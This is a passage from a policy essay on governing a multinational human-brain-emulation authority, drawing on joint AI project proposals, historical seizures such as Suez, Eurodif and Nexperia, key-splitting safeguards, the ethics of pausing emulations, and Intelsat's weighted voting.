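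Bostrom is probably right that selling shares would be quicker than negotiating a treaty. But shares protect an investor's income better than they protect access. If a Dutch pension fund had owned part of Anthropic in June, it would have kept its stake while Dutch users lost access to the models. Bostrom acknowledges that a host might restrict exports in this way. Owning stock would therefore do little to reassure states that mainly fear being cut off, and those states are the most likely to want a joint project.

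### What changes if the product is a human emulation?

These proposals were not designed for emulation, so their implications for it are inferences. The most awkward implication concerns loyalty. Members of Forethought's proposed project would agree on a specification for their AI, which could forbid it to be loyal to any one country or person. Nobody could write such a specification for a human emulation, because the emulation would begin with the memories, nationality and affections of the person whose brain was scanned. Members would have to agree on who that person should be. If an authority that included China ran an emulation of an American engineer, it would be giving an American a position of great trust. Composites made from donors in several countries might reduce this problem, if they work.

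The MAGIC proposal would isolate powerful systems from the internet and divide the work so that no scientist knew too much. These rules would be far harsher than intended if applied to a human emulation. Isolation is a reasonable precaution for an AI model, but for an emulation it would be more like solitary confinement, and the emulation could not resign as the laboratory's staff could. The authority might let the emulation have company and censored news, but each contact with the outside could let secrets, or the emulation itself, escape.

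MAGIC's and Forethought's definitions of forbidden work would not carry over to emulation either. Both limit the number of calculations used to train a model, MAGIC at 10^24 and Forethought at 10^27. Researchers build an emulation mainly by scanning and fitting, so it might never count as a large training run. If regulators instead counted the calculations needed to run it, one emulation at Schons's estimate of ten exaflops would pass MAGIC's limit in 28 hours and Forethought's in about three years. Neither length of time is related to how dangerous the emulation is. The authority would do better to base its limit on the amount of brain tissue imaged and the number of templates held.

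CFG's plan for releasing models, by contrast, is too open at the start for emulation. CFG would publish its early models freely, license later ones to trusted companies if they became too dangerous to publish, and, if they became more dangerous still, keep the models and let customers use them remotely. This works when capabilities rise gradually, but a human template would have to go straight to the last stage. CFG's two tiers of membership would suit emulation well. Partial members could work on flies and mice while full members shared responsibility for human templates.

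CFG also wants members to agree in advance on events that would trigger stricter oversight, so that they don't have to redesign the institution in a crisis. This approach would suit an emulation charter whose rules changed after the first mouse emulation. It would be easier to apply to emulation than to AI, where capabilities can improve several times a year.

Emulation might be a more realistic goal than frontier AI for the bridge powers, because no country has a commanding lead and the early work needs microscopes more than vast data centres. The fear of dependency would apply too, since a country that rented emulations from a foreign owner could lose them as suddenly as European users lost Anthropic's models. Abecassis and colleagues count it as an advantage that a project with many members would find it hard to withhold its technology from the world, but this would be a serious weakness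 if the emulations were made from human templates.

The two plans based on shares, Intelsat for AGI and Bostrom's company, have a different problem. Their investors would expect profits, and an emulation company would earn them from the work of its copies. Each shareholder would gain from longer hours and fewer rights for beings that may be people. If a court ruled that emulations were people, the company might lose its most valuable property, so investors would have a strong reason to fight the case. Bostrom's idea of recruiting powerful investors as protectors would strengthen that opposition. Member states of an authority would have the same financial interest, but they could give up profits in the founding treaty.

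Bostrom's objection about security, however, is stronger for emulation than for AI. Members of an authority would expect to send scientists to work beside its templates, while shareholders can own part of a company without doing so. His objection about existing companies hardly applies, because emulation has no large companies to buy out. An authority could combine features of both models by selling the services of willing emulations to members and outsiders while paying no dividends.

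### Does a joint project distract from red lines?

In 2026 some campaigners for an AI treaty argued that a CERN for AI would waste effort, because the world is short of enforcement and political will, not research. They thought a pause combined with a merger of the leading companies might reduce the danger, but they saw no prospect of that happening. They considered a European laboratory politically possible, but expected it to trail the leaders by two or three generations of models and do little for safety. They preferred that governments agree on red lines, which no developer may cross, and then create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency to check compliance.

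Restrictions and joint development can support each other. The Future of Life Institute (2024) proposed pairing an inspectorate with a joint laboratory. Only countries that accepted verifiable limits could import large numbers of AI chips, and the laboratory would share its models under the inspectorate's supervision. States would get something in return for their restraint, which a prohibition alone does not offer. Intelsat for AGI applies the same principle by giving equity to countries in good standing.

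This reply doesn't defend a laboratory that rewards nobody for obeying a limit, because such a laboratory isn't part of the bargain. CFG's plan is mostly of this kind. CFG would answer that Europe also needs the technology. That may be true, but then the project should be judged as industrial policy. Abecassis and colleagues connect their proposal to safety somewhat better, arguing that countries with a strong model of their own would have more influence when the rules are negotiated. But their partnership would have to succeed first, and the rules may be negotiated before it does.

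*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes no joint laboratory. It would halt dangerous advances until they could proceed safely, while letting people keep using today's safe applications. MAGIC would combine a similar ban with an exception for one developer. That exception might allow research on safe designs to continue, but it would also leave one laboratory that everyone else had reason to fear.

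The objection is weaker for emulation because no company is about to produce a human template. Governments could therefore agree on limits and inspections first and decide about a joint laboratory years later. Opening the laboratory before agreeing on limits would be unsafe, since its methods would spread in the meantime.

### Governments are mostly discussing oversight

In 2026 governments have talked a great deal about oversight bodies, which set standards and check what others build. They have said very little about joint development, in which states build and own something together.

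The clearest example is President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which leaders and ministers of 21 countries signed with the European Commission in September. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the signatories want companies to test models before release and let outside experts assess them. They also ask UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI passed agreed thresholds. The body would not develop AI. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Three of those are among the nine founders Forethought has in mind, so the countries in its coalition don't yet agree even on supervision. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to broker a global agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency.

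The UN already hosts such talks. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) described a July meeting in Geneva as the first at which all UN members gathered specifically to discuss AI governance. On 23 September, AI experts and executives addressed the Security Council. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio asked for a shared incident-reporting system, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for common standards and ways to verify what AI can do. These requests all concern oversight, even though Bengio co-authored the bridge-powers blueprint.

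OpenAI had gone further in May by supporting a governance body led by the United States with China as a member. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that the body would set safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on the riskiest uses of AI. The United States would lead it, as in Intelsat for AGI, but members would not share models.

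The two governments have also talked directly. After a summit in September, Axios reported that they had agreed on an AI dialogue, and the United States announced a channel for handling incidents. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, President Trump said that both sides saw a need for "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. A shared laboratory would require more trust than an incident channel, because each country would have to let the other's scientists in.

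European governments fund AI development, but mostly by supporting separate teams. Next Frontier AI (2026), a European competition for new approaches to AI, chose ten teams from five countries in July. In June, the Dutch members of parliament Klos and Dassen asked their government, in *Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen* (2026), to take the lead with European partners in providing computing power, research and talent for frontier models. This would help others build such models, but they did not ask for a jointly owned laboratory. CFG has urged the EU to turn RAISE into such a laboratory, with its own research teams and a central site.

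Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), issued on 9 November, is probably the closest that leaders have come to the language of joint development. It refers to a "common responsibility in building advanced artificial intelligence" that is safe and widely available, but this wording does not commit anyone to share a budget or a model.

An emulation authority that owned templates would therefore need a kind of agreement that governments have not yet reached even for AI, which worries them far more. An interim treaty would require much less agreement. If the 21 countries get the body they asked for, it could, besides working on AI, receive notices of plans to emulate a mammal. Member states would then not have to create a new organisation before there were any templates to own.

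## Could a host state seize the project?

A host state could seize the project. The consultants who designed the Atomic Development Authority in 1946 assumed the same of its plants. In their chapter on the authority's organisation, which Atomic Archive reproduces, they accepted that the authority could not defend a plant by force against the country around it. The United Nations might post soldiers there, but they would be "little more than a token". The consultants relied instead on what they called a strategic balance. The charter would include a plan to spread plants and stockpiles over several countries, so that a state that seized those on its soil would gain no advantage over others with similar ones on theirs.

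The authority would also keep its stocks of bomb material as small as it economically could and denature them where practical, so a state that seized a plant would need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war. Everyone would know about the seizure from the first day. The consultants wanted danger signals so simple and vivid that the public would understand them at once. In their section on the transition, also on Atomic Archive, they expected other countries to use the warning to take countermeasures, alone or together.

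No such balance existed in 1946, because America's main plants were all on its own soil. The consultants conceded that other countries could rely only on American goodwill or on secret programmes of their own. An emulation authority would start in much the same position if its first laboratory were in one country. Nobody seems to have published an analysis of how a host might seize an emulation project, so what follows is mostly inference from atomic energy, AI proposals and a few business disputes.

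### Equal sites, unequal computers

A strategic balance is in one respect easier to achieve with software than with uranium. Seizing a plant in 1946 would have deprived everyone else of its output, whereas a state that seized a template would only have a copy, and the other members could keep using theirs. Storing copies at two sites in different countries would be enough to prevent one host from ending up with the only template.

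But a template is useless without computers, and the authority would own only a small part of the world's supply. If the treaty collapsed and every member kept a copy of the template, each could run as many emulations as its national data centres allowed. Based on late-2025 figures from Abecassis and colleagues, the United States could run five times as many as China and fifteen times as many as the EU. Placing equal laboratories in all three would protect them against losing the technology, but it would not make them equally powerful.

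The year of warning would mostly disappear, because a template is ready to run and a host could send it to another data centre within days. How long other countries had to respond would then depend on the price of computing. They would have years if the seizure came soon after the first human emulation, when the host could run only a few dozen copies, but might have only days if it came two decades later.

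In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) similarly think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They also expect emulation to be more likely to destabilise relations between countries if computing power is easy to steal. They had computer security in mind, but a government that seized a data centre would also be stealing computing power, and on a very large scale.

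The danger signal is the hardest part of the 1946 plan to reproduce. The plan's consultants could assume that seizure meant soldiers at the gate, but seizing a template probably wouldn't require them, because a host could copy it without taking anything away. The host's intelligence service might tap a cable, alter a machine during delivery or recruit an employee, and the laboratory would keep running as usual. The other members might suspect something only years later, when the host's companies began to do work that the members couldn't explain.

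Adding sites makes secret copying more likely, just as giving every member its own copy would. If each site had a 2% risk of theft per year, going from one site with an unlocked template to three would raise the chance of at least one theft within ten years from 18% to 45%. The second and third sites provide most of the balance, because they end the first host's monopoly and make it harder for two hosts to conspire. After that, each new site adds less balance but almost as much risk. The authority could ease this tradeoff by storing encrypted templates in many countries and unlocking them in only two or three.

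### What a host could do

A government can pressure a laboratory on its territory in many ways, and sending soldiers is probably the least likely. The table compares them.

| Method | Would other members notice? | Does treaty immunity forbid it? | What would the host gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed force | At once | Yes | The computers and everything running on them |
| Nationalisation | At once | Yes | Legal title, which adds little to possession |
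| Emergency powers over management | Usually | Yes, unless the treaty has a security exception | A veto over the authority's decisions |
| Secret orders to its citizens on the staff | Perhaps never | Only on paper | Copies of unlocked files |
| Cutting off electricity | At once | Only if the treaty guarantees supply | A stoppage, and bargaining power |
| Export controls on chips | Yes, the rules are public | No | A gradual hold over sites at home and abroad |

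CERN's immunity is set out in its 1955 agreement with Switzerland. Swiss officials may not enter its buildings without permission, and they may not search, requisition or confiscate its property. Its archives are also inviolable. France has granted similar protection on its side of the border. These rules block police warrants, creditors' court orders and emergency laws, which removes most of the lawful ways to take control of a laboratory. A government that still wanted control would have to break a treaty in public, which would restore some of the clear signal that the consultants wanted.

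Immunity does not stop a government that is willing to break the treaty. In November 1979 militants occupied the American embassy in Tehran, which was inviolable under a convention that Iran had ratified. That December the International Court of Justice ordered Iran to release the hostages, and the following May it ruled against Iran, but the hostages were not freed until January 1981. Host agreements also tend to contain exceptions. CERN's lets the Swiss government take the precautions it needs for Switzerland's security. Such a clause is harmless for a physics laboratory, but a government could interpret it very broadly if the laboratory held a human template.

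Immunity also does not guarantee supplies from outside the site, such as electricity. If each processor draws about a kilowatt with its cooling, one emulation on 20,000 processors would need 20 megawatts, and a site running 50 emulations would need as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Data centres usually keep enough fuel to run their own generators for a day or two. A host that cut the power would not obtain the template, but it could stop the work until the authority gave in. The ITER treaty obliges the host to provide electricity, and an emulation treaty would need the same promise. Backup generators would also be sensible, to give the authority time to save every emulation and move the files elsewhere.

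A country can also put pressure on sites that it doesn't host. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau and other places under an American arms embargo. The government had filed the rule for public inspection only three days before it took effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for buyers with American headquarters. BIS (2026), the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by renting computers in third countries.

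An authority with a data centre in Singapore would probably need American permission for every shipment of replacement chips. If it hired out emulations to Chinese companies, the rule on remote access might apply as well. It is less clear whether that rule would cover a treaty organisation that had China as a member. Refusing permission would weaken a site gradually, since chips already in place would keep working for years. But the United States could do this to sites in every other country without seizing one, and a strategic balance based only on counting buildings would not account for that.

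### Suez, Eurodif and Nexperia

Governments have taken control of foreign-owned property many times, and three cases resemble a host state seizing the project. None involved a treaty organisation with CERN's immunities, so they are better evidence of what governments are willing to do, and of how owners can respond, than of how well immunity works.

The Suez Canal Company had its headquarters in Paris and the British government owned 44% of its shares, but it was registered in Egypt. An 1888 treaty guaranteed free passage to ships of all countries but did not protect the company. On 26 July 1956 President Nasser announced that Egypt was nationalising it, and his men took over its offices while he was still speaking. Most of the foreign pilots who guided ships through the canal walked out in September, but Egypt replaced them and traffic continued. Britain and France then attacked under a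 secret plan with Israel, but American financial pressure helped force them to withdraw by the end of December. Egypt kept the canal and agreed in 1958 to pay the shareholders about $81 million.

The owners had valuable shares, indispensable staff and powerful governments behind them, as an emulation authority would hope to have, but these weren't enough to protect them. An authority should be especially wary of relying on a staff walkout. Few people can build a template today, but running a finished one would require much less expertise, and the emulations themselves might be able to do some of the work.

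Iran's experience with Eurodif is closer to what would happen to a member that fell out with the host. Eurodif was a multinational company that enriched uranium in southern France. In the 1970s the Shah's government lent $1 billion towards the plant and acquired an indirect 10% stake, with a right to 10% of the output. After the 1979 revolution Iran stopped its payments and demanded its money back. It later asked for its share of the uranium, and France refused. A settlement in 1991 brought France's total repayments to about $1.6 billion. Iran remained a shareholder but never received any enriched uranium, and its officials have cited Eurodif ever since as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

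France didn't have to seize anything, since the plant was already on its territory. Iran had also broken its commitments first, so a loyal member might not be treated the same way. But the case shows how a dispute over money can become a dispute over access, and that waiting does the host little harm in such a dispute. A member of an emulation authority might likewise get its contribution back and never be allowed to run a copy.

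The third case is still going on. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and other products. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister issued an order under a 1952 emergency law that let him block Nexperia's decisions, because he feared that its technology and production would move to China. A week later an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, and put almost all the shares under a trustee. China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, which packaged most of its chips. Carmakers began to run short of chips, and in November the minister suspended his order, but the court's measures stayed in force.

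Chinese and Dutch courts have since intervened in the dispute. In August a court in Dongguan froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets and Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). On 11 November the Amsterdam court barred Wingtech from interfering in Nexperia's daily business and ordered it to withdraw some of its claims in China, as Nieuws.nl's *Wingtech vecht uitspraak over Nexperia aan* (2026) reported. The order carries fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

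Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that, according to the officials the Dutch court appointed, Wingtech now controls Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries, which have in effect separated from the rest of the company. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace them. Wingtech says the officials proposed making the split formal, with outside investors taking control of everything outside China, and calls this expropriation. The officials deny trying to expropriate Wingtech or preparing to divide the company.

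Spreading the factories over two countries restrained the Dutch government, which backed down within weeks once China stopped the exports. The consultants wanted a balance in which each country had similar plants, but Nexperia's were complementary, so neither country could make finished chips in the usual quantities without the other. An emulation authority could create the same mutual dependence during scanning, for instance by imaging tissue in one country and tracing neurons in another. The dependence would end once the last site finished the template, because that site would then have everything it needed.

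### Switches that other members hold

Forethought has proposed technical safeguards for its "Intelsat for AGI" that might work where treaties and shared ownership do not. The project would spread its data centres over the founding members' territory, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. The project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, who could unlock them only if two-thirds agreed. The switches and the encryption are meant to stop the United States from taking full control of the data centres once they had produced AGI.

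Forethought's plan relies mostly on other safeguards against seizure because it doesn't divide computing power equally among the host countries. The United States would host half of it, eight times the average for the other founders. Forethought accepts this because it would make the United States more likely to join and because electricity there is relatively cheap. An emulation authority would have less reason to make this concession while no country is far ahead.

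With a simple off switch, a host that sends troops into a data centre can cut the cable before anyone abroad presses the button. It would be safer if the computers ran only while they kept receiving signed messages from the other members and stopped when too few arrived, so that cutting the cable would shut them down. The host might still find a way round this lock if it had months to work on the hardware, so the lock should also erase the keys stored on the site. Members would have to be able to inspect the lock thoroughly. In Forethought's plan, the main host is the United States, home to Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, and the other founders would be unlikely to want to rely on an American company's assurance that the lock worked.

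Switches also give their holders a means of blackmail. Suppose each of nine founders has a 1% chance per year of stopping the project by mistake, in a panic or to win a quarrel. If any founder can stop it alone, the chance of at least one stoppage is about 9% a year and 60% over ten years. Requiring several founders to act together would make these stoppages less likely, but it would also help a host prevent a justified shutdown.

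Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a version of the plan with fuller footnotes, says that the United States might not accept foreign control of the switches. It mentions a milder alternative, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder would own a fixed share of the chips and could destroy only those. This would limit the damage from one founder's bad judgement. But a host that owned half the chips would still have half the project, which would be more than enough for emulation, because a template that runs on 20,000 processors would be just as useful if the other founders destroyed another 500,000.

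None of these switches would help against secret copying, since nobody would know when to press them.

### Splitting a key by hand

Encryption protects a stored template against both open and secret seizure, as long as the host can't get the key. The authority could encrypt a template with a key, which is a long number, and divide that key among its members. Forethought suggests dividing it with a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Simply cutting the number into pieces would be worse, because each piece would reveal part of the key and losing one could make the template unreadable forever.

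It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one point does not. Suppose that the secret key is 5, there are three members, and any two of them should be able to recover it. Someone picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line 5 + 3x. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means dividing each result by 11 and keeping only the remainder. Each member receives one point on the line:

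- At x = 1, 5 + 3 = 8, so the first member's share is 8.
- At x = 2, 5 + 6 = 11, which leaves a remainder of 0, so the second member's share is 0.
- At x = 3, 5 + 9 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 3, so the third member's share is 3.

The secret is the line's value at x = 0. To find it, the first two members compare shares. The value changes from 8 at x = 1 to 0 at x = 2, a change of −8, which is the same as 3 modulo 11. The slope is therefore 3, and one step back from 8 gives the secret, 5. The second and third members also find a slope of 3, and two steps back from 0 gives −6, which is 5 modulo 11. The first and third members see the value change by −5, or 6 modulo 11, over two steps. Half of 6 is 3, so they get the same slope and the same secret.

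A member acting alone learns nothing about the secret. The first member knows that the line passes through 8 at x = 1. A secret of 0 would require a slope of 8, a secret of 1 would require a slope of 7, and so on up to a secret of 10 and a slope of 9. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely, so the share of 8 gives no reason to prefer any of them, however much computing power the member has.

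A real key would be a number with up to 78 digits, and the arithmetic would use a prime number larger than the key instead of 11. To require more than two members, the authority would replace the line with a curve. Three points determine a parabola, and six determine a fifth-degree curve, which Forethought's rule of six founders out of nine would need. How many key-holders to require is a question of voting rules, since any missing holder could have the effect of a veto.

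This method would suit templates well. A template would take up petabytes, but each share of the key would fit on a sheet of paper. Members could keep complete encrypted copies in a dozen countries, and a host that seized one could not read it. In 1946 the consultants hoped that denatured fuel would delay a state by two or three years. Good encryption should delay a host for as long as the key stayed secret and nobody broke the code, although the host could keep the drives and wait for better methods of attack. In a forum reply about its Intelsat proposal, Forethought adds that dividing encrypted pieces among members would also slow the spread of the technology between them.

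Splitting would not protect the template from the people who made it. They would finish it in a laboratory on some state's territory, and that state could copy it before they encrypted it. The authority could ask observers from several members to watch this step, and it could choose a host with few spare processors.

### A running emulation is unlocked

The larger problem is that an encrypted template has to be decrypted before anyone can use it. When enough members combined their shares to decrypt it, the emulation's whole structure and current state would be in the memory of processors in the host state. If the host copied that memory, the other members could no longer stop it by withholding their shares.

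Some processors keep data encrypted in memory and decrypt it only inside the chip. This would keep out a thief with only remote access, but probably not a host with engineers in the building. In 2025 academic researchers extracted secret keys from such processors by reading signals between the processor and its memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Manufacturers can fix particular weaknesses, but a host could study a seized machine in a laboratory for years. Processors can also compute on data that stays encrypted throughout, but this is usually at least a thousand times slower, so a single emulation might need 20 million processors to run at the same speed.

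The running emulation could also be divided between two countries. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain, and many of their signals take ten milliseconds or more to cross. A signal in an optical cable covers 1,000 kilometres in about five milliseconds. If each fibre carried a few signals a second, a 100-gigabit line could carry them all. In principle, an emulation could therefore run at natural speed with its left half in one country and its right half in another, and neither host would ever have the whole template. At ten times natural speed, the sites would have to be within about 200 kilometres of each other.

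Nobody seems to have proposed splitting the emulation between two host states, and doing so has serious drawbacks. Either host could stop the emulation by disconnecting its half. Half a template might also be worth stealing. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to treat severe epilepsy, and many of these children later walk and talk. An adult's brain would adapt less well, but a host with a copy of one half could experiment on it indefinitely.

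The authority can protect stored templates much better than running ones, so the number of unlocked copies matters more than the number of files. It could keep everything locked except the emulations that members had agreed to run, and run those in the countries that would gain least from stealing them. A small country with few data centres of its own would be a safer host than the United States or China, although it might be easier for a powerful neighbour to pressure.

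### May members switch off a person?

Forethought designed its switches for AI models, but using one to stop a human emulation could wrong the emulation. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that an emulation deserves moral consideration if there is a non-negligible probability that it has interests of its own. They list wrongful destruction among the ways developers could easily mistreat one, even while following ordinary safety procedures. By that standard, members would have to consider the emulation's interests when deciding whether to use the switch.

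In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) imagines a genie who offers to give life to a frozen embryo, on condition that the child grows up with an undetectable implant that can alter its personality or kill it at the press of a button. Accepting seems permissible if whoever holds the button is always just, and clearly wrong if everyone is a sadist. Chomanski thinks that in the real world it depends on what we can expect the holder to do. An emulation would be in the child's position for its whole life, because it depends on hardware that other people control.

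Here, governments would hold the switch to protect themselves, not the emulation. They would be most likely to use it during a crisis, when they were frightened and had little time. If Chomanski is right that the holder's expected behaviour decides the matter, this is a strong argument against a switch that destroys emulations.

This argument is weaker against a host state that pauses the emulations. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says that people could stop emulations, delete them and restore them from backups, which "confuses many ethical systems" because death is usually bad for several connected reasons. A paused emulation doesn't suffer or lose memories, but it loses time with people who go on living without it. If nobody ever restarts it, the pause is hard to distinguish from death.

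The project could design a shutdown around this difference. If an emulation's three petabytes were spread over 20,000 processors, each processor would have to save about 150 gigabytes, which takes two and a half minutes at one gigabyte per second. The site could encrypt the data, send recent changes to a backup in another country throughout the day, and erase its own keys last. The host would have only processors and unreadable files, and the emulations could resume elsewhere, having lost a few minutes or hours. Resuming them would require another site with 20,000 free processors per emulation, so destroying chips, as in Finnveden's variant, would be a mistake unless there were plenty to spare.

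If a switch pauses the emulations, somebody must also restart them. Under a rule like Forethought's, the members would need a two-thirds majority to unlock the files, at a time when one member had seized a site and the others were probably arguing about how to respond. The charter should therefore oblige members to restart paused emulations within a fixed time, and to set aside the computers and money in advance. If members aren't willing to promise that, they shouldn't install the switch, and they probably shouldn't run human emulations anywhere they think they might need one.

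Consent would help somewhat. Chomanski points out that a new person can't agree to be created in such a vulnerable condition. But a donor could study the shutdown rules before the scan and refuse to go ahead, and if the donor accepted them, the emulation would remember doing so. The emulation might still change its mind later, and the authority would have to decide whether to let it leave a site it no longer considered safe. Consent would mean much less for a composite of many donors, because none of them could speak for the resulting mind.

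Sandberg, quoted by Chomanski, suggests that emulated people should have legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, since it is in a sense their body. He also mentions encrypted simulation and tamper-resistant hardware. Members would want much the same protections against a host state, so a site well defended against seizure could protect its emulations too. Chomanski is sceptical, because the enforcers would be no more trustworthy than the people they were meant to restrain. He would prefer to let emulations choose between several competing protectors, or even between countries.

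A strategic balance among host states could give emulations some choice of host. If the authority had sites in three countries, an emulation that distrusted one host could ask to move to another, and hosts that wanted its work would have a reason to treat it well. The authority's legal immunity could leave emulations worse off, because the rule that keeps the host's police out of the laboratory would also keep out a judge who wanted to hear an emulation's complaint. It would also give the host a pretext for seizing the project. A government that wanted the template could say it was rescuing people whom foreigners could switch off, and this might be true. The authority could weaken that pretext by giving emulations access to an independent court from the start.

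## Could voting rules paralyse the authority or hand it to one member?

A state can capture the authority by controlling its votes, or stop its work by blocking them, without seizing the laboratories or cutting off their electricity. If a proposal needs a certain share of the votes to pass, any group that holds more than the remainder can defeat it. A higher threshold therefore makes the authority harder to capture but easier to paralyse. Baruch and Gromyko's quarrel over the veto in 1946 was partly about this trade-off.

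No one seems to have proposed voting rules for an emulation authority. The most useful evidence comes from Intelsat, whose members bargained over votes for almost a decade, and from Forethought's plan to adapt Intelsat for AGI. The claims about emulation below are inferences from those two sources and from arithmetic.

### Four ways to count votes

Under unanimity, a proposal passes only if every member accepts it. Under one state, one vote, which CERN's council uses, each member has one vote however much it pays. Weighted voting gives some members more votes than others, usually because they invest more or use more of the service. A double majority requires a proposal to win two counts. EU governments, for example, can pass most laws only if at least 55% of them agree and their countries contain at least 65% of the EU's population.

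The table applies these rules to an imaginary authority with nine members. The largest pays 52% of the budget and the others pay 6% each.

| Rule | Who can impose a decision? | Who can block one? |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Only all nine together | Any member |
| One state, one vote; simple majority | Any five, who might pay only 30% | Any five |
| Votes weighted by payment; simple majority | The largest alone | The largest alone |
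| Votes weighted by payment; two-thirds | The largest with three others | The largest alone, or any six others |
| Two-thirds of weighted votes and two-thirds of members | The largest with five others | The largest alone, or any four others |

The double majority protects small members well, but it also lets four states that pay 24% of the budget block any decision. This kind of blocking has happened at the International Monetary Fund, where changing members' voting shares requires 85% of the votes and the United States has about 16.5%. In 2010 the Fund's governors agreed to give China and other fast-growing countries larger shares, but the change took effect only in January 2016 because the US Congress took five years to approve it.

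Posner and Sykes, in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, find all the main voting systems unsatisfactory. They blame the difficulty of designing a good system more than the selfishness of great powers. They suggest quadratic voting, in which members buy votes on each question and the total price rises with the square of the number bought. A state that cared a great deal about a question could win, but it would pay heavily. They concede that governments may find the idea too unusual to adopt soon, and rich states would find votes easier to afford.

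Many organisations avoid formal votes. Gould (2016), in *What Consensus?*, coded the rules of 219 international organisations and found a widespread and abrupt increase in decision-making by consensus. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, by the economists Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli, offers one reason why unanimity is so common. Their model assumes that nobody can force a sovereign country to obey a vote it has lost, which makes unanimity the best rule in a wide range of cases.

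The assumption would hold for only part of an emulation authority's work. A majority could not make a member close a secret laboratory at home, so rules about what states do on their own territory would need nearly every member's consent. But if each member held part of the key to a template, a state that lost a vote on unlocking it could not run it alone. The authority could therefore use majority voting for decisions about its own property.

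States that can be outvoted usually want the right to leave. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans found that organisations created between 1945 and 2014 were more likely to have exit clauses if they decided by majority or weighted votes. They interpret the right to leave as insurance for weak members. Offering it would be risky for an emulation authority, because a departing member might take the authority's methods with it.

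### How the United States kept control of Intelsat

The United States could have built a satellite network alone. It had a large technical lead, and Comsat, a company set up under a 1962 act of Congress, had ordered the first satellite before any treaty existed. But according to Forethought, the US government wanted a quick victory in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also expected that AT&T would otherwise build a private system that served mostly rich countries. In August 1964 it agreed interim terms with European countries, Canada, Australia and Japan. Intelsat launched its first satellite the following April and covered the globe in 1969, in time for the moon landing.

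Each country's votes were based on its expected use of the satellites, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, which raised the American share because of calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Basing votes on use would be harder for an emulation authority, because a member could gain votes by running more copies. Basing them on population would have the same flaw if the law ever recognised emulations as residents, since a state with cheap computers could then increase its population by running more of them.

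The treaty text, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), gives the United States 61.0% of the votes, Canada, Australia and Japan 8.5% between them, and the Europeans 30.5%. Later members could hold at most 17%, and every founder's share would shrink in proportion to make room. The American share could therefore fall only to 83% of 61.0%, or 50.6%, so the other members could never outvote the United States on a question that needed a simple majority. Forethought puts the original American share at 60.1%, which looks like a slip, and a share of that size could have fallen below half.

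Fourteen kinds of decision needed more support, including the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts, launches and the price of the service. The votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's own vote by at least 12.5 points. The United States could still block anything, because all the others together had only 39 points. To pass a proposal, it needed 12.5 of those 39. If Canada, Australia and Japan supported it, it needed another four from Europe. Britain (8.4), France (6.1) or Germany (6.1) could each provide enough, as could Italy and Switzerland together (4.2). The European members could therefore block a proposal only if they stayed almost completely united.

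The margin fell to 8.5 points if members had not agreed within 60 days on the budget, contracts, launches or choice of satellite for the first global system. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 points, and the United States had insisted on bringing them into the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe. After 60 days Europe could no longer block these proposals alone, but it could with any one of the three. The United States and Britain were a tenth of a point short of being able to carry a proposal by themselves.

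Europe's position also weakened as Intelsat grew. The margins were fixed numbers of points, so new members could help to supply them. Once newcomers held about 4.4% of the votes, they could join Canada, Australia and Japan to supply the full 12.5 points without Europe. The American veto was safe however many countries joined. Members that relied on a blocking share in an emulation authority would therefore have to watch the admission rules as closely as the voting rules.

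The United States drew its control from management as well as votes. Comsat cast the American vote, the largest of any member's, and also managed the satellite system, proposing budgets and recommending satellites. Whoever ran an emulation authority's laboratory would have similar influence, since governments can vote only on the options they know about.

Forethought reports that Intelsat took most decisions unanimously. Its members may have had similar interests, or they may have rarely contested votes whose result they could predict. The interim rules did not paralyse Intelsat, but its members were mostly friendly countries that all wanted satellites.

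### Giving up the veto

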